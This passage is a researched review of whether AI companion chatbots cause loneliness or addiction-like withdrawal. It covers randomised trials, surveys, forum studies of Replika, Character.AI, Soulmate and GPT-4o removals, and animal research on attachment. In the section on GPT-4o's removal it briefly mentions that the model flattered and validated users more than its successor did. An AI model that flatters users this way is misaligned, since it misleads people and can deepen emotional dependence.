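Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human. Those who saw it as more human also thought it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, but their social health scores did not improve correspondingly. People can evidently misjudge how a chatbot has affected their social life, so researchers need to measure mood repeatedly rather than ask users whether the chatbot has helped or harmed them.

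PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a more favourable result over a longer period. The control group could attend mental health events and use counselling services. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika group was less lonely one, three and five months later. A falling baseline would have produced the opposite result, provided that the groups didn't differ in some other important way.

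None of these studies found that companions made the average user lonelier, and Kirk and colleagues found no overall effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health. However, the researchers who set a daily amount of use chose only 10 or 15 minutes, which leaves plenty of time for recovery. The trials could also have missed a vulnerable minority, since only 78 Replika users finished Guingrich and Graziano's trial.

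### Why longer use went with more loneliness

The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT seems at first to contradict these results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some chose their own topics, some got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

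Fang and colleagues compared the nine resulting groups on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The first version of their paper reported some small differences between groups after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. The revised version reports no significant effects of either the type of chatbot or the subject of conversation.

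People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The associations were small, and the largest was with emotional dependence.

These associations don't show that longer use caused the worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, but participants chose how long to use them. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of the trial. His evenings are empty, so he talks to ChatGPT for longer, and he ends the month lonelier. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start doesn't fix this, because he wasn't lonely then.

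Randomly assigning people to voice or text partly tests whether longer use makes them lonelier. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. Because assignment was random, personal troubles should have been about equally common in both groups. If the extra minutes made people lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier, but the groups did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence because about two extra minutes a day may be too few to matter, and the voice may have comforted people in ways that offset any harm.

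The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did socialising, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The link between longer use and loneliness is also weak among people who chose to use companion chatbots. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used one at least weekly for a month or more. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly related to loneliness.

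Once Liu and colleagues adjusted for personality, the size of people's social networks and other factors, session length no longer predicted loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) and having few social contacts predicted it much better. This suggests that most of the loneliness had other causes. But if chatbots make people lose touch with their friends, adjusting for the size of their social networks would hide some of the harm.

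Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles. "Fulfilled Dependent Users", 18% of the sample, had some of the longest sessions and scored high for problematic use, yet were less lonely than average. "Lonely Moderate Users", 14% of the sample, had similar problematic use scores but were much lonelier. The profiles overlapped a lot, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that some people use companions heavily without feeling low, at least for the first year or so. Most of these users had not been using companions for longer than that.

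### When the low mood comes first

Loneliness and heavy use would also go together if people who already felt bad turned to chatbots to cope, which psychologists call compensatory use. In *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) apply a theory that Kardefelt-Winther developed for general internet use. The theory treats apparent addiction as an attempt to meet needs that a person can't meet offline. On this view, such use can still cause problems, but the unhappiness behind it comes from the person's life rather than the technology.

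Yao and colleagues surveyed 563 chatbot users and found more problematic use among people with low self-esteem. Social anxiety, a wish to escape from reality and absorption in the conversations seemed to explain part of the link. The theory of compensatory use predicts this pattern, but problematic use could also lower self-esteem, for example when someone neglects their friends and work for a chatbot.

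Other evidence fits compensatory use. In their 2025 survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which was associated with lower well-being. Yet people who used chatbots more intensively for any purpose had higher well-being. We would expect the opposite if long hours with a chatbot generally lowered people's mood. Well-being seems to have depended more on what people wanted from the chatbot than on how much they used it.

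Lonely people may also talk for longer. De Freitas and colleagues sampled 3,201 conversations on the companion app Cleverbot and found that those in which users mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. Part of this difference probably arises because longer conversations give people more chances to mention that they are lonely.

A study of Reddit posts shows how hard it is to rule out compensatory use. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the chatbots during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone whose partner has just died will probably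 write sadder posts over the next few months, with or without Replika. A comparison group can show the chatbot's effect only if its members were going through something similar.

### Two routes to the same survey answer

The table shows how two invented people rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 each evening before they open a companion app. Marta starts chatting for fun, and the chats make her feel worse between conversations. Ben's best friend moves abroad in the first week, and Ben later downloads the app for company.

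| Week | Marta's loneliness | Marta's minutes a day | Ben's loneliness | Ben's minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 40 |
| 8 | 7 | 60 | 7 | 60 |

Marta and Ben would give the same answers to a survey in week 8. If the survey also included contented people who don't use chatbots, it would show that heavier users are lonelier, whether the users were all like Marta or all like Ben.

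Starting the survey a little earlier wouldn't necessarily help. Between weeks 4 and 8, Marta and Ben both feel lonely and then use the chatbot more, so loneliness predicts later use in both cases. They differ in the earlier weeks, when Marta started chatting before she grew lonely, while Ben grew lonely first.

Daily measurements of new users would reveal this difference. Researchers could start a few weeks before people first use a companion, asking them at random times of day how they feel, and later asking before each conversation as well. They could then check whether someone feels worse than usual the day after an unusually long session. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of lasting traits such as shyness.

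It doesn't remove the influence of a bad week, which can cause both long sessions and low mood the next day. To address that, researchers could limit people to ten minutes a day during randomly chosen months. If conversations lower baseline mood, mood before chatting should improve by the end of a limited month, perhaps after getting worse at first. Someone like Ben would feel no better, and might feel worse.

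### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

The best evidence on whether loneliness or social chatbot use comes first is from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed the same adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

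Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, which gave different answers.

| Measure | Did it predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict a worse score later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader scale of social connection | Yes, when connection was low | No |

People who felt isolated or poorly connected tended to use chatbots more four months later. This supports compensatory use, although the allostatic model also predicts that people who feel worse will use chatbots more. Chatbot use was also linked to later isolation, which compensatory use alone doesn't explain. Together, the two links form the kind of loop that the allostatic model describes.

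But the second link appeared on only one measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbots would be less likely to change it. That is plausible, and a lowered baseline should affect people's feelings before it changes how they see their social lives. The link with isolation may also have been a chance result, since Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

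Something else could also have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Hedrih reports that the researchers asked about major events such as moving home or a breakup, but people can drift away from their friends without any such event. They might try a chatbot as they begin to drift away and feel truly isolated only several months later.

Average social use of chatbots also did not change significantly over the year. It should have risen if loneliness and chatting had been reinforcing each other in most users. A four-month gap is far too long to show whether people feel worse in the hours or days after a conversation.

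### Time taken from friends and sleep

Chatbot use could also make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others, which researchers call displacement. Displacement can do serious harm without producing an opponent process. A person who chats until 3 a.m. will feel bad the next day because they are tired, and would feel just as bad if they had stayed up reading a novel.

Displacement could explain Folk and Dunn's results as well as the allostatic model does. A lonely person turns to a chatbot, sees friends less often, becomes lonelier and chats more. The loss of time with friends keeps this cycle going, so the user might still enjoy every conversation as much as the first and feel fine on any evening they go out.

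Zhang and colleagues found results that fit displacement in their year-long study of Character.AI users. At the follow-up survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for in-person time, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant.

The part of the link that ran through in-person time was very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would be expected to have about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being by this route. For this analysis, Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, in-person time and well-being in the same survey, so they can't show that chatting came before the loss of company. People could have turned to chatbots because they had nobody to see. After adjusting for earlier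 well-being and later use, the researchers found that how intensively people used chatbots at the start of the study didn't directly predict their well-being a year later.

In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who used the study's chatbot longer also socialised less, but the chatbot probably didn't take up time they would have spent with others. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Those who used it longer may have had fewer social plans that month.

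Displacement is more plausible for people who spend hours a day with a companion, such as the teenager on the Character.AI forum who skipped meals and slept badly. Its effect also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who cancels dinner with a friend to talk to a chatbot may lose much more than someone who would have spent the hour watching television alone.

The table compares what each account predicts. Several could be true of the same person.

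| What to observe | Lowered baseline | Compensatory use | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before the person first used a companion | Can be normal | Already low | Can be normal |
| Mood the day after a long session | Lower, even if the person slept well and saw friends | No lower than their troubles would explain | Lower if they lost sleep or company |
| Mood after several weeks of lighter use | Mostly recovers, perhaps after an initial dip | Stays low unless their life improves | Recovers if they sleep more or see more people |

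Researchers could distinguish a lowered baseline from displacement by recording people's sleep and time with others as well as their mood. People who chat only on their regular train commute, when they would otherwise be looking out of the window, would be especially informative. They lose no sleep or company by chatting, so displacement would not explain a fall in their mood. If their mood fell over several weeks and recovered when they chatted less, that would be much better evidence for the allostatic model than any existing survey.

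## What happens when the chatbot is taken away

When a company shuts down a chatbot or changes it drastically, many users lose it at the same time, whether or not they wanted to stop. Researchers could hardly arrange this themselves, so these events are useful natural experiments.

| Date | Event | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removed erotic role-play | Existing users could restore it from 24 March |
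| September 2023 | The companion app Soulmate closed | Permanent |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users | It returned within days |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI restricted users under 18, then barred them from open-ended chat | No return |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Permanent |
| 15 July 2026 | The Chinese apps Doubao and Qwen dropped companion characters | Doubao users had three months to move theirs to another app |

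Users who lose access to a companion chatbot often describe their distress as withdrawal. But distress after stopping counts as withdrawal only if repeated use caused it, and these users have several other reasons to be upset.

### Four explanations for the same distress

A user who loses a chatbot may be in withdrawal, grieving for a particular companion, annoyed at losing a useful service, or lonely again. The table shows what we should expect in each case, based on how people react to losing drugs, other people and ordinary products.

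| Explanation | Timing | Bodily symptoms | Would another chatbot do? | If the old one returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Starts after the last conversation; the worst fades over days or weeks | Possible, such as restlessness or poor sleep | Yes, if it is equally rewarding | Quick relief |
| Grief | Can start when the user hears the news; can last for months | Also possible | Often not | Relief only if it seems to be the same companion |
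| Frustration | Starts at once; ends when the user finds a substitute | Few | Yes, if it works as well | Relief, perhaps with lasting distrust |
| Returning loneliness | Builds up without company; lasts until the person finds some | Whatever the person had before | Yes, if it is good company | Relief |

Whether a replacement helps is a better test of addiction than bodily symptoms, because bereaved people also sleep badly and lose their appetite. Another opioid relieves a heroin user's withdrawal, but meeting a man of similar age and temperament would not console a widow.

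A user might reject a replacement chatbot for reasons other than mourning. In incentive-sensitisation theory, wanting can become tied to particular cues, such as a companion's name or voice, which a replacement may lack. The replacement might also be worse than the original.

Timing can sometimes rule out withdrawal. A person who is upset while they can still use the chatbot is not yet in withdrawal, though a drug user may also dread running out. In the month-long British trial, for example, sadness about the conversations ending rose mainly in the last week, before participants had lost access.

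Withdrawal is hardest to distinguish from a return of earlier loneliness. To tell them apart, we would need to know how people felt before they first used a chatbot, and the studies of chatbots being taken away didn't measure that.

### Outages on Character.AI

The UK's AI Security Institute studied posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum over several days. Users normally posted about 33 times an hour, but during an outage on 10 June they posted roughly 1,000 times an hour.

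Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some asked other users for support. Others wrote about disrupted sleep or neglected responsibilities. The Institute describes the anxiety, depression and restlessness as symptoms of withdrawal, but it doesn't report how many such posts there were or how the researchers identified them.

The forum had about 2.5 million members, so even the peak rate was only one post an hour for every 2,500 members. Some of these posts were probably from people asking whether the app was down for everyone. A post about neglected homework is also ambiguous, because the writer may have neglected it while using the chatbot rather than after losing it.

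The speed of the reaction fits the allostatic model, but people also complain within minutes when a banking app fails. All four explanations predict that users will feel better once the service returns, so the end of an outage doesn't help to distinguish between them. The posts do suggest that some users are dependent on the chatbot.

### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject".

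De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 per day and positive posts from 24 to 60. Most of the increase came from people posting about four times as much. The share of posts that were negative rose less, from about 25% to 38%.

The removal probably caused the increase in negativity, because negativity didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. Sadness was the most common emotion after the removal, but it was not significantly more common than anger, fear or surprise. We can't tell from these posts alone how many users were grieving and how many were angry customers.

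A survey in the same paper separates the two more clearly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing their companion and several other things, and to rate their reactions from 0 to 100. Users expected to be as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika, at about 75 points each. But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app, their car or any other product. Replika scored 64 for mourning, compared with 75 for a pet.

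Frustration at a lost service therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. But these people were only imagining a loss, and the researchers recruited them through Replika's official channels, which probably attract its keenest users. One of the two mourning questions was whether life would have less meaning, and a person who expected to be lonely again might also agree that it would.

Vasiliu compares the grief, anger and distress users felt after Replika removed sexual role-play to withdrawal. It seems doubtful that they were in withdrawal from chatbot company in general, because they could still talk to their Replika all day. They might have been in withdrawal from sexual role-play, but then another erotic chatbot should have helped.

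De Freitas and colleagues suggest instead that users felt they had lost their original companion, even though an app with the same name still answered them. Someone might react similarly if their affectionate partner came home one evening cold and distant. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users feel this loss when an update changes several of the features by which they recognise a companion. If so, minor changes would cause little grief, even if they annoyed users.

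The return of erotic role-play on 24 March could have tested whether users were mourning a companion or missed only a feature. Getting the feature back should have satisfied those who missed only that, while mourners would also have needed to feel that their old companion was back. The posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected end in February, so they can't show how users reacted to the return.

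### When users try to replace a companion

In September 2023, Soulmate's users learned that they had about a week left with their companions, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online. According to Scientific American, she obtained ethics approval in about 24 hours and questioned 58 users in the days before and after the app closed.

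Most users described losing their companion as a death, whether metaphorical or literal. Some were deeply distraught, while a few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Users often planned for the end with their companions. Any grief they felt in the week before the shutdown can't have been withdrawal, because they could still talk to their companions.

Most users coped by saving their companion's personality and recreating it on another platform. Unlike a drug user finding a new supplier, they were trying to bring back the same companion rather than find any chatbot that would talk to them. Their reactions also depended on what they thought a companion was, which withdrawal doesn't obviously explain. Users who believed it could move to another service tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it was inseparable from the app mourned it as permanently dead.

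More recent accounts from China describe how well such replacements work. In July 2026, new rules banned AI services that "induce emotional dependence", and Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes four Doubao users who reacted quite differently.

Li, a 24-year-old student, had talked for more than five hours a day to a character from a video game. After losing him, she created similar characters on other platforms, but none was as good. Chen had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend. She moved her data to Doubao's sister app and paid for another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same, and she would gladly have paid to get the old one back.

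Both women had access to other chatbots and were still unhappy, which looks more like grief than withdrawal. Chen's case is less clear, because Sixth Tone describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. She may have been unable to control her use and also mourned what she lost.

The other two users fit different explanations. Tang had used Doubao to develop stories about her own characters. She gave up on the sister app because she found it a worse product, with advertisements and characters that easily slipped out of role. Wang had few friends at school and had turned to her chatbot for advice late at night. Her life gradually became boring without it, as we would expect if an old need had returned.

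Four people in a news story can't show which reaction is most common. But they reacted differently to losing the same service under the same rules, so it would be a mistake to look for one explanation that covers every user.

### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it within days, following protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model.

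The first removal came close to directly testing whether another chatbot could replace the lost one, because users immediately had GPT-5 in the same app. If they had been in withdrawal from chatbot company, GPT-5 should have given them some relief.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6% that did both. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Few people described moving to another service. Lai thinks this is because many saw their companion as inseparable from the model.

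It is less certain that GPT-5 was an equivalent dose. It validated users less than GPT-4o had, and some people found it less creative or disliked its manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that the newer ones had not lost empathy. If so, users rejected a replacement that was about as empathetic. But they may have missed GPT-4o's flattery or humour, in which case their complaints would resemble a drug user's complaints about a weaker drug.

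Many people were also angry about how OpenAI had made the change. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The posts that mentioned losing a choice weren't significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Anger at OpenAI and grief for a companion therefore seem to be partly separate reactions, though the figures are rough because Lai identified these themes by searching for set words and phrases. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) likewise quotes some Japanese and English users who felt they had lost a friend and others who complained about poor reasoning.

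All of this evidence is one-sided because it comes from posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which someone who switched to GPT-5 and felt fine had no reason to use. Lai's posts also came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected a much larger sample of 61,846 posts, up to March 2026, but searched for the same hashtag.

People's reactions also depended on how human their companion seemed. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about losing or leaving a companion. Users who gave their companion a name and called it "he" or "she" tended to write about heartbreak. Those who treated it as a tool were more often annoyed and more willing to consider alternatives.

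Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user loaded saved conversations into new chatbots, watched each copy go wrong and felt as if the companion had died again. The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

That is a clear description of lost control, and the pain seems serious. But the behavior the user couldn't stop was trying to revive a particular companion. An addiction model could explain this as continuing to want something that no longer brings pleasure. It could also be a form of grief that is unusually hard to resolve, because the user can always try another setting and there is no death to confirm that the companion is gone.

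### Limits for teenagers, and thirty disruptions compared

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day before removing it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users described the ban as "absolute hell".

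The two-hour limit resembles the way doctors reduce the dose of a drug before stopping it. If long sessions had lowered teenagers' emotional baseline, the limit might have given it some time to recover and made the ban easier to bear. Grief or loneliness would not ease in the same way. To test this, researchers would have needed to follow the same teenagers before the limit, during it and after the ban. Forum posts can't replace that data because they rarely include how much the writer had been chatting.

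In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 such disruptions and analysed 19 of them together, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. The data ran from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. The researchers adjusted for trends on forums that the disruptions should not have affected (those about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa).

Automated classifiers estimated how many posts expressed each kind of distress. The table shows how the odds of such posts changed when a disruption began. The last two columns compare disruptions with and without a particular feature, and a dash means that Do and colleagues found no clear effect.

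| Kind of distress | Average disruption | Extra change if users lost something that sustained the relationship | Extra change if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

These changes are smaller than they may look. If 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before an average disruption, about 2.2% would afterwards. The average change is probably also too high, because the researchers included a disruption only if users had publicly objected to it or had lost a companion completely.

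Distress rose more when users lost a companion, or an important way of interacting with it, than when the product merely became worse or less convenient. Grief, returning loneliness and withdrawal all explain this difference more easily than frustration with a service does, since each should be stronger after a greater loss.

Loneliness rose less when companies let users export their conversations, keep using the old version for a while or say farewell. This fits grief, because such help can preserve part of the relationship or give people a proper ending. But continued access would also ease withdrawal, and Do and colleagues did not separate the kinds of help.

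The rise in stress faded by about 0.4% a day, fast enough to disappear in roughly two weeks. That would fit withdrawal or frustration better than long-lasting grief. But the measurements describe forums rather than individuals, so stress could also have faded because upset users left or had nothing more to say.

Forum studies are prone to selection bias because distressed people are more likely to post, and a controversy can attract people who had rarely posted before. Do and colleagues measured each forum before the disruption, but they did not measure the earlier mood of the people who later wrote about their loss.

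### Giving up social media or a phone

Experiments with other media avoid some of these problems, because researchers can measure the same people before, during and after a break. In 2018, Stefan Stieger and David Lewetz published a study in which 152 people tried to give up social media for a week. Participants rated their mood, boredom and craving three times a day. Craving and boredom rose during the break, and 59% of participants used social media at least once. But participants' negative mood did not increase, and they didn't use social media much more than usual afterwards.

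A 2019 experiment by Thomas Wilcockson and colleagues found something similar when people gave up their smartphones for 24 hours. Craving rose, but mood and anxiety did not change noticeably. In a much larger trial, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. On average, these users became slightly happier than those who kept their accounts and used Facebook less after the trial ended.

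Stieger and Lewetz describe the craving and boredom as withdrawal symptoms, but their results don't establish that repeated use caused them. Someone who gave up novels for a week might also be bored and miss them. The results fit incentive-sensitisation theory better than the allostatic model, because people wanted to resume use but didn't feel much worse. Habit could also explain these results.

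These findings may not carry over to AI companions. People who leave Facebook can still phone their friends, and participants in all three experiments knew that they could return. Li could not return, and she had lost the character she would normally have talked to about it.

A similar experiment with companion users could test whether a replacement relieves their distress. Researchers would pay regular users to give up their companion for a month, and randomly choose half of them to receive an unfamiliar chatbot that strangers had rated as equally good company. Grief for a particular companion would be an unlikely explanation if the new chatbot relieved most of the distress. If people talked to it every evening and still missed the old one just as much, withdrawal from chatbot company in general would be unlikely. The other half would show how people fare without a chatbot, and whether they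 start to feel better after a few weeks or only when they find someone else to talk to.

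## Attachment and the need for company

Many users who lost a chatbot seemed to grieve for it rather than go through withdrawal. But Solomon and Corbit, whose theory led to the allostatic model, thought grief was itself a kind of withdrawal. If they were right, attachment to a chatbot supports the comparison with drugs, but the comparison would then also fit every close relationship, including healthy ones.

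### Opponent processes in love and imprinting

According to Solomon and Corbit, new lovers feel ecstatic together and lonely apart. After several years, being together feels comfortable and normal, but separation brings intense, lasting grief. They concluded that such couples have "become addicted to one another". The month-long British trial found a weak version of this pattern, as relationship-seeking chatbots became less engaging while people grew sadder about losing them. Since the pattern also occurs in marriages, it can't by itself show that someone is addicted to a chatbot.

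Solomon and Corbit cited no experiments on couples and relied on supposed common knowledge about love. Their experimental evidence on attachment came from imprinting, in which ducklings become attached to a moving object they see soon after hatching. When the object disappears, a duckling gives distress calls for several minutes, and it calls more after repeated removals. It can also learn to push a pole to bring the object back.

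Solomon (1980), in *Recent Experiments Testing an Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, describes an experiment by M. D. Starr on what makes this distress grow. Four groups of ducklings each spent six minutes in total with a substitute mother. Three groups saw it for 30 seconds at a time, with breaks of different lengths, and the fourth saw it for six minutes without a break. Starr recorded how much the ducklings called in the minute after each removal.

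| Break between exposures | Distress calls after removal |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Rose until they filled about three-quarters of the minute |
| 2 minutes | Rose, but levelled off lower |
| 5 minutes | Did not rise |
| None | Filled about three-quarters of the minute at the first removal |

The last group called just as much the first time the object disappeared, before the ducklings could have learned that calling brought it back. Solomon concluded that time with the object strengthens the opponent process and that the process fades during time away, taking between two and five minutes to do so in ducklings. In the earlier calculation, a five-minute break would bring r, the share of the opponent process that survives until the next session, close to zero.

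Starr also found that newly hatched ducklings' distress grew quickly with a substitute mother that honked, even when the breaks were longer than five minutes. If people respond similarly, users may need longer breaks from a more engaging chatbot, but we can't use the ducklings' recovery time to estimate how long an adult would need.

The theory doesn't fully explain how ducklings behave either. They typically pause for several seconds after the object disappears before they start calling. Eiserer (1990), in *Effects of environmental novelty on distress vocalizations of ducklings*, considers this a problem because, under the theory, the opponent process is already active when the object disappears and should be felt at once. The pause was shorter when something unfamiliar and probably frightening was nearby, so fear seems to add to the distress. *Chapter 9 Summary*, from an Oxford University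 Press textbook on learning, notes that the growth of opponent processes may depend more on learning than Solomon and Corbit supposed.

### Voles that lose a partner

Prairie voles are a better model of adult relationships because they form lasting pairs, which rats and mice do not. In *The CRF System Mediates Increased Passive Stress-Coping Behavior*, Bosch, Nair and colleagues (2009) housed male voles with either an unfamiliar female or a brother. After five days they separated half of the males in each group from their companion, and four days later tested how the males coped with stress, for example by forcing them to swim.

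Losing a female made males more passive in these tests, but losing a brother did not. Researchers treat this passivity as a sign of something like depression. When Bosch and colleagues blocked the brain's receptors for CRF, the stress chemical that the allostatic model links to withdrawal, the passivity disappeared but the males remained bonded to their partners. They speculate that CRF makes separation unpleasant and so drives partners back together.

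This resembles the experiments in which CRF blockers reduced drinking in alcohol-dependent rats. But living with a female raised CRF gene activity in one brain region, whether or not the male later lost her. The review *On the nature of grief* suggests that forming a bond prepares the CRF system to respond to a later separation, which would make this preparation part of a normal bond.

Dynorphin, the other main stress chemical in Koob and Le Moal's account, shows a similar pattern. Bales and Rogers (2022), in *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin*, report that its gene becomes more active in the nucleus accumbens during a pair's first two weeks together. In titi monkeys, which also live in pairs, a drug that blocks dynorphin's receptor reduced the restless movement that follows separation.

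In the allostatic model of addiction, overuse changes the brain's stress circuits. In voles, a few days with a mate are enough to start the same changes, without any overuse. If researchers found a similar stress response in people who had lost a chatbot, it would be at least as much evidence of attachment as of addiction.

The experiments also show that the distress is closely tied to one individual. Bales and Rogers describe a study in which some male voles bonded with the female they lived with, while others did not come to prefer her to other females. Separation made the bonded males more anxious and more sensitive to pain, but had neither effect on the unbonded ones. Titi monkeys call out and move around when they lose their mate, but not when they lose another family member, and the company of other familiar monkeys doesn't calm them. Users who rejected every replacement for their chatbot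 behaved in a somewhat similar way.

A pair bond may fade differently from a craving. After four weeks apart, male voles no longer preferred their old partner to a stranger, although their stress hormones were still high. Drug craving, by contrast, often grows during the first month of abstinence. The comparison is rough because choosing between two females is a different test from working for a drug.

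### What love and addiction share

Dopamine, corticotropin-releasing factor and the body's own opioids are involved in both attachment and drug addiction. One explanation is that these systems evolved to bind parents to their young and mates to each other, and that drugs exploit them. Fisher, Xu and colleagues (2016) write in *Intense, Passionate, Romantic Love* that people who have recently fallen in love show euphoria, craving, tolerance, withdrawal and relapse. Brain scans of people in love show activity in dopamine-rich regions that are also active in addiction. Fisher and colleagues call romantic love a natural and often positive addiction.

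This makes it plausible that a chatbot could engage the same systems, since its conversation resembles a person's. But if drugs exploit circuits that evolved for attachment, activity in those circuits doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Attachment also involves the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which seem to tie the reward to a particular individual in a way that drugs don't.

Love and addiction also tend to develop differently. Zou, Song and colleagues (2016) point out in *Romantic Love vs. Drug Addiction May Inspire a New Treatment for Addiction* that the addiction-like features of early love gradually disappear as a relationship progresses. Someone who thinks about a chatbot all day in the first month may therefore be infatuated. It would be more worrying if they were just as preoccupied two years later and had cut back on other parts of their life for it.

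Even negative reinforcement, which is central to the allostatic model, helps keep ordinary couples together. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* argues that the rewards of a partner's company help form a bond, while the unpleasantness of separation helps maintain it. Someone who phones home from a business trip because they're lonely is relieving a bad feeling, as is someone who opens a companion app for the same reason.

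### Hunger for company

The main argument against the comparison with drugs is that people need company, as they need food. A hungry person craves food, feels worse without it and gets relief from eating, but is not addicted to food. The craving helps the body regulate itself. Researchers apply the same idea to company in the theory of social homeostasis. According to this theory, the brain compares how much contact a person has with how much they need, and motivates them to make up any shortfall.

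Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared isolation with hunger in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Forty sociable adults spent ten hours alone in a room without phones, social media or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food, and they also had an ordinary day for comparison. After each day, the researchers scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

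Isolation made 36 of the 40 participants lonelier. On a 100-point scale, their craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, while their craving for food averaged 80 after fasting. The scans focused on a part of the midbrain where many cells release dopamine. The areas within it that are most sensitive to reward and novelty responded more strongly to social pictures after isolation than after fasting.

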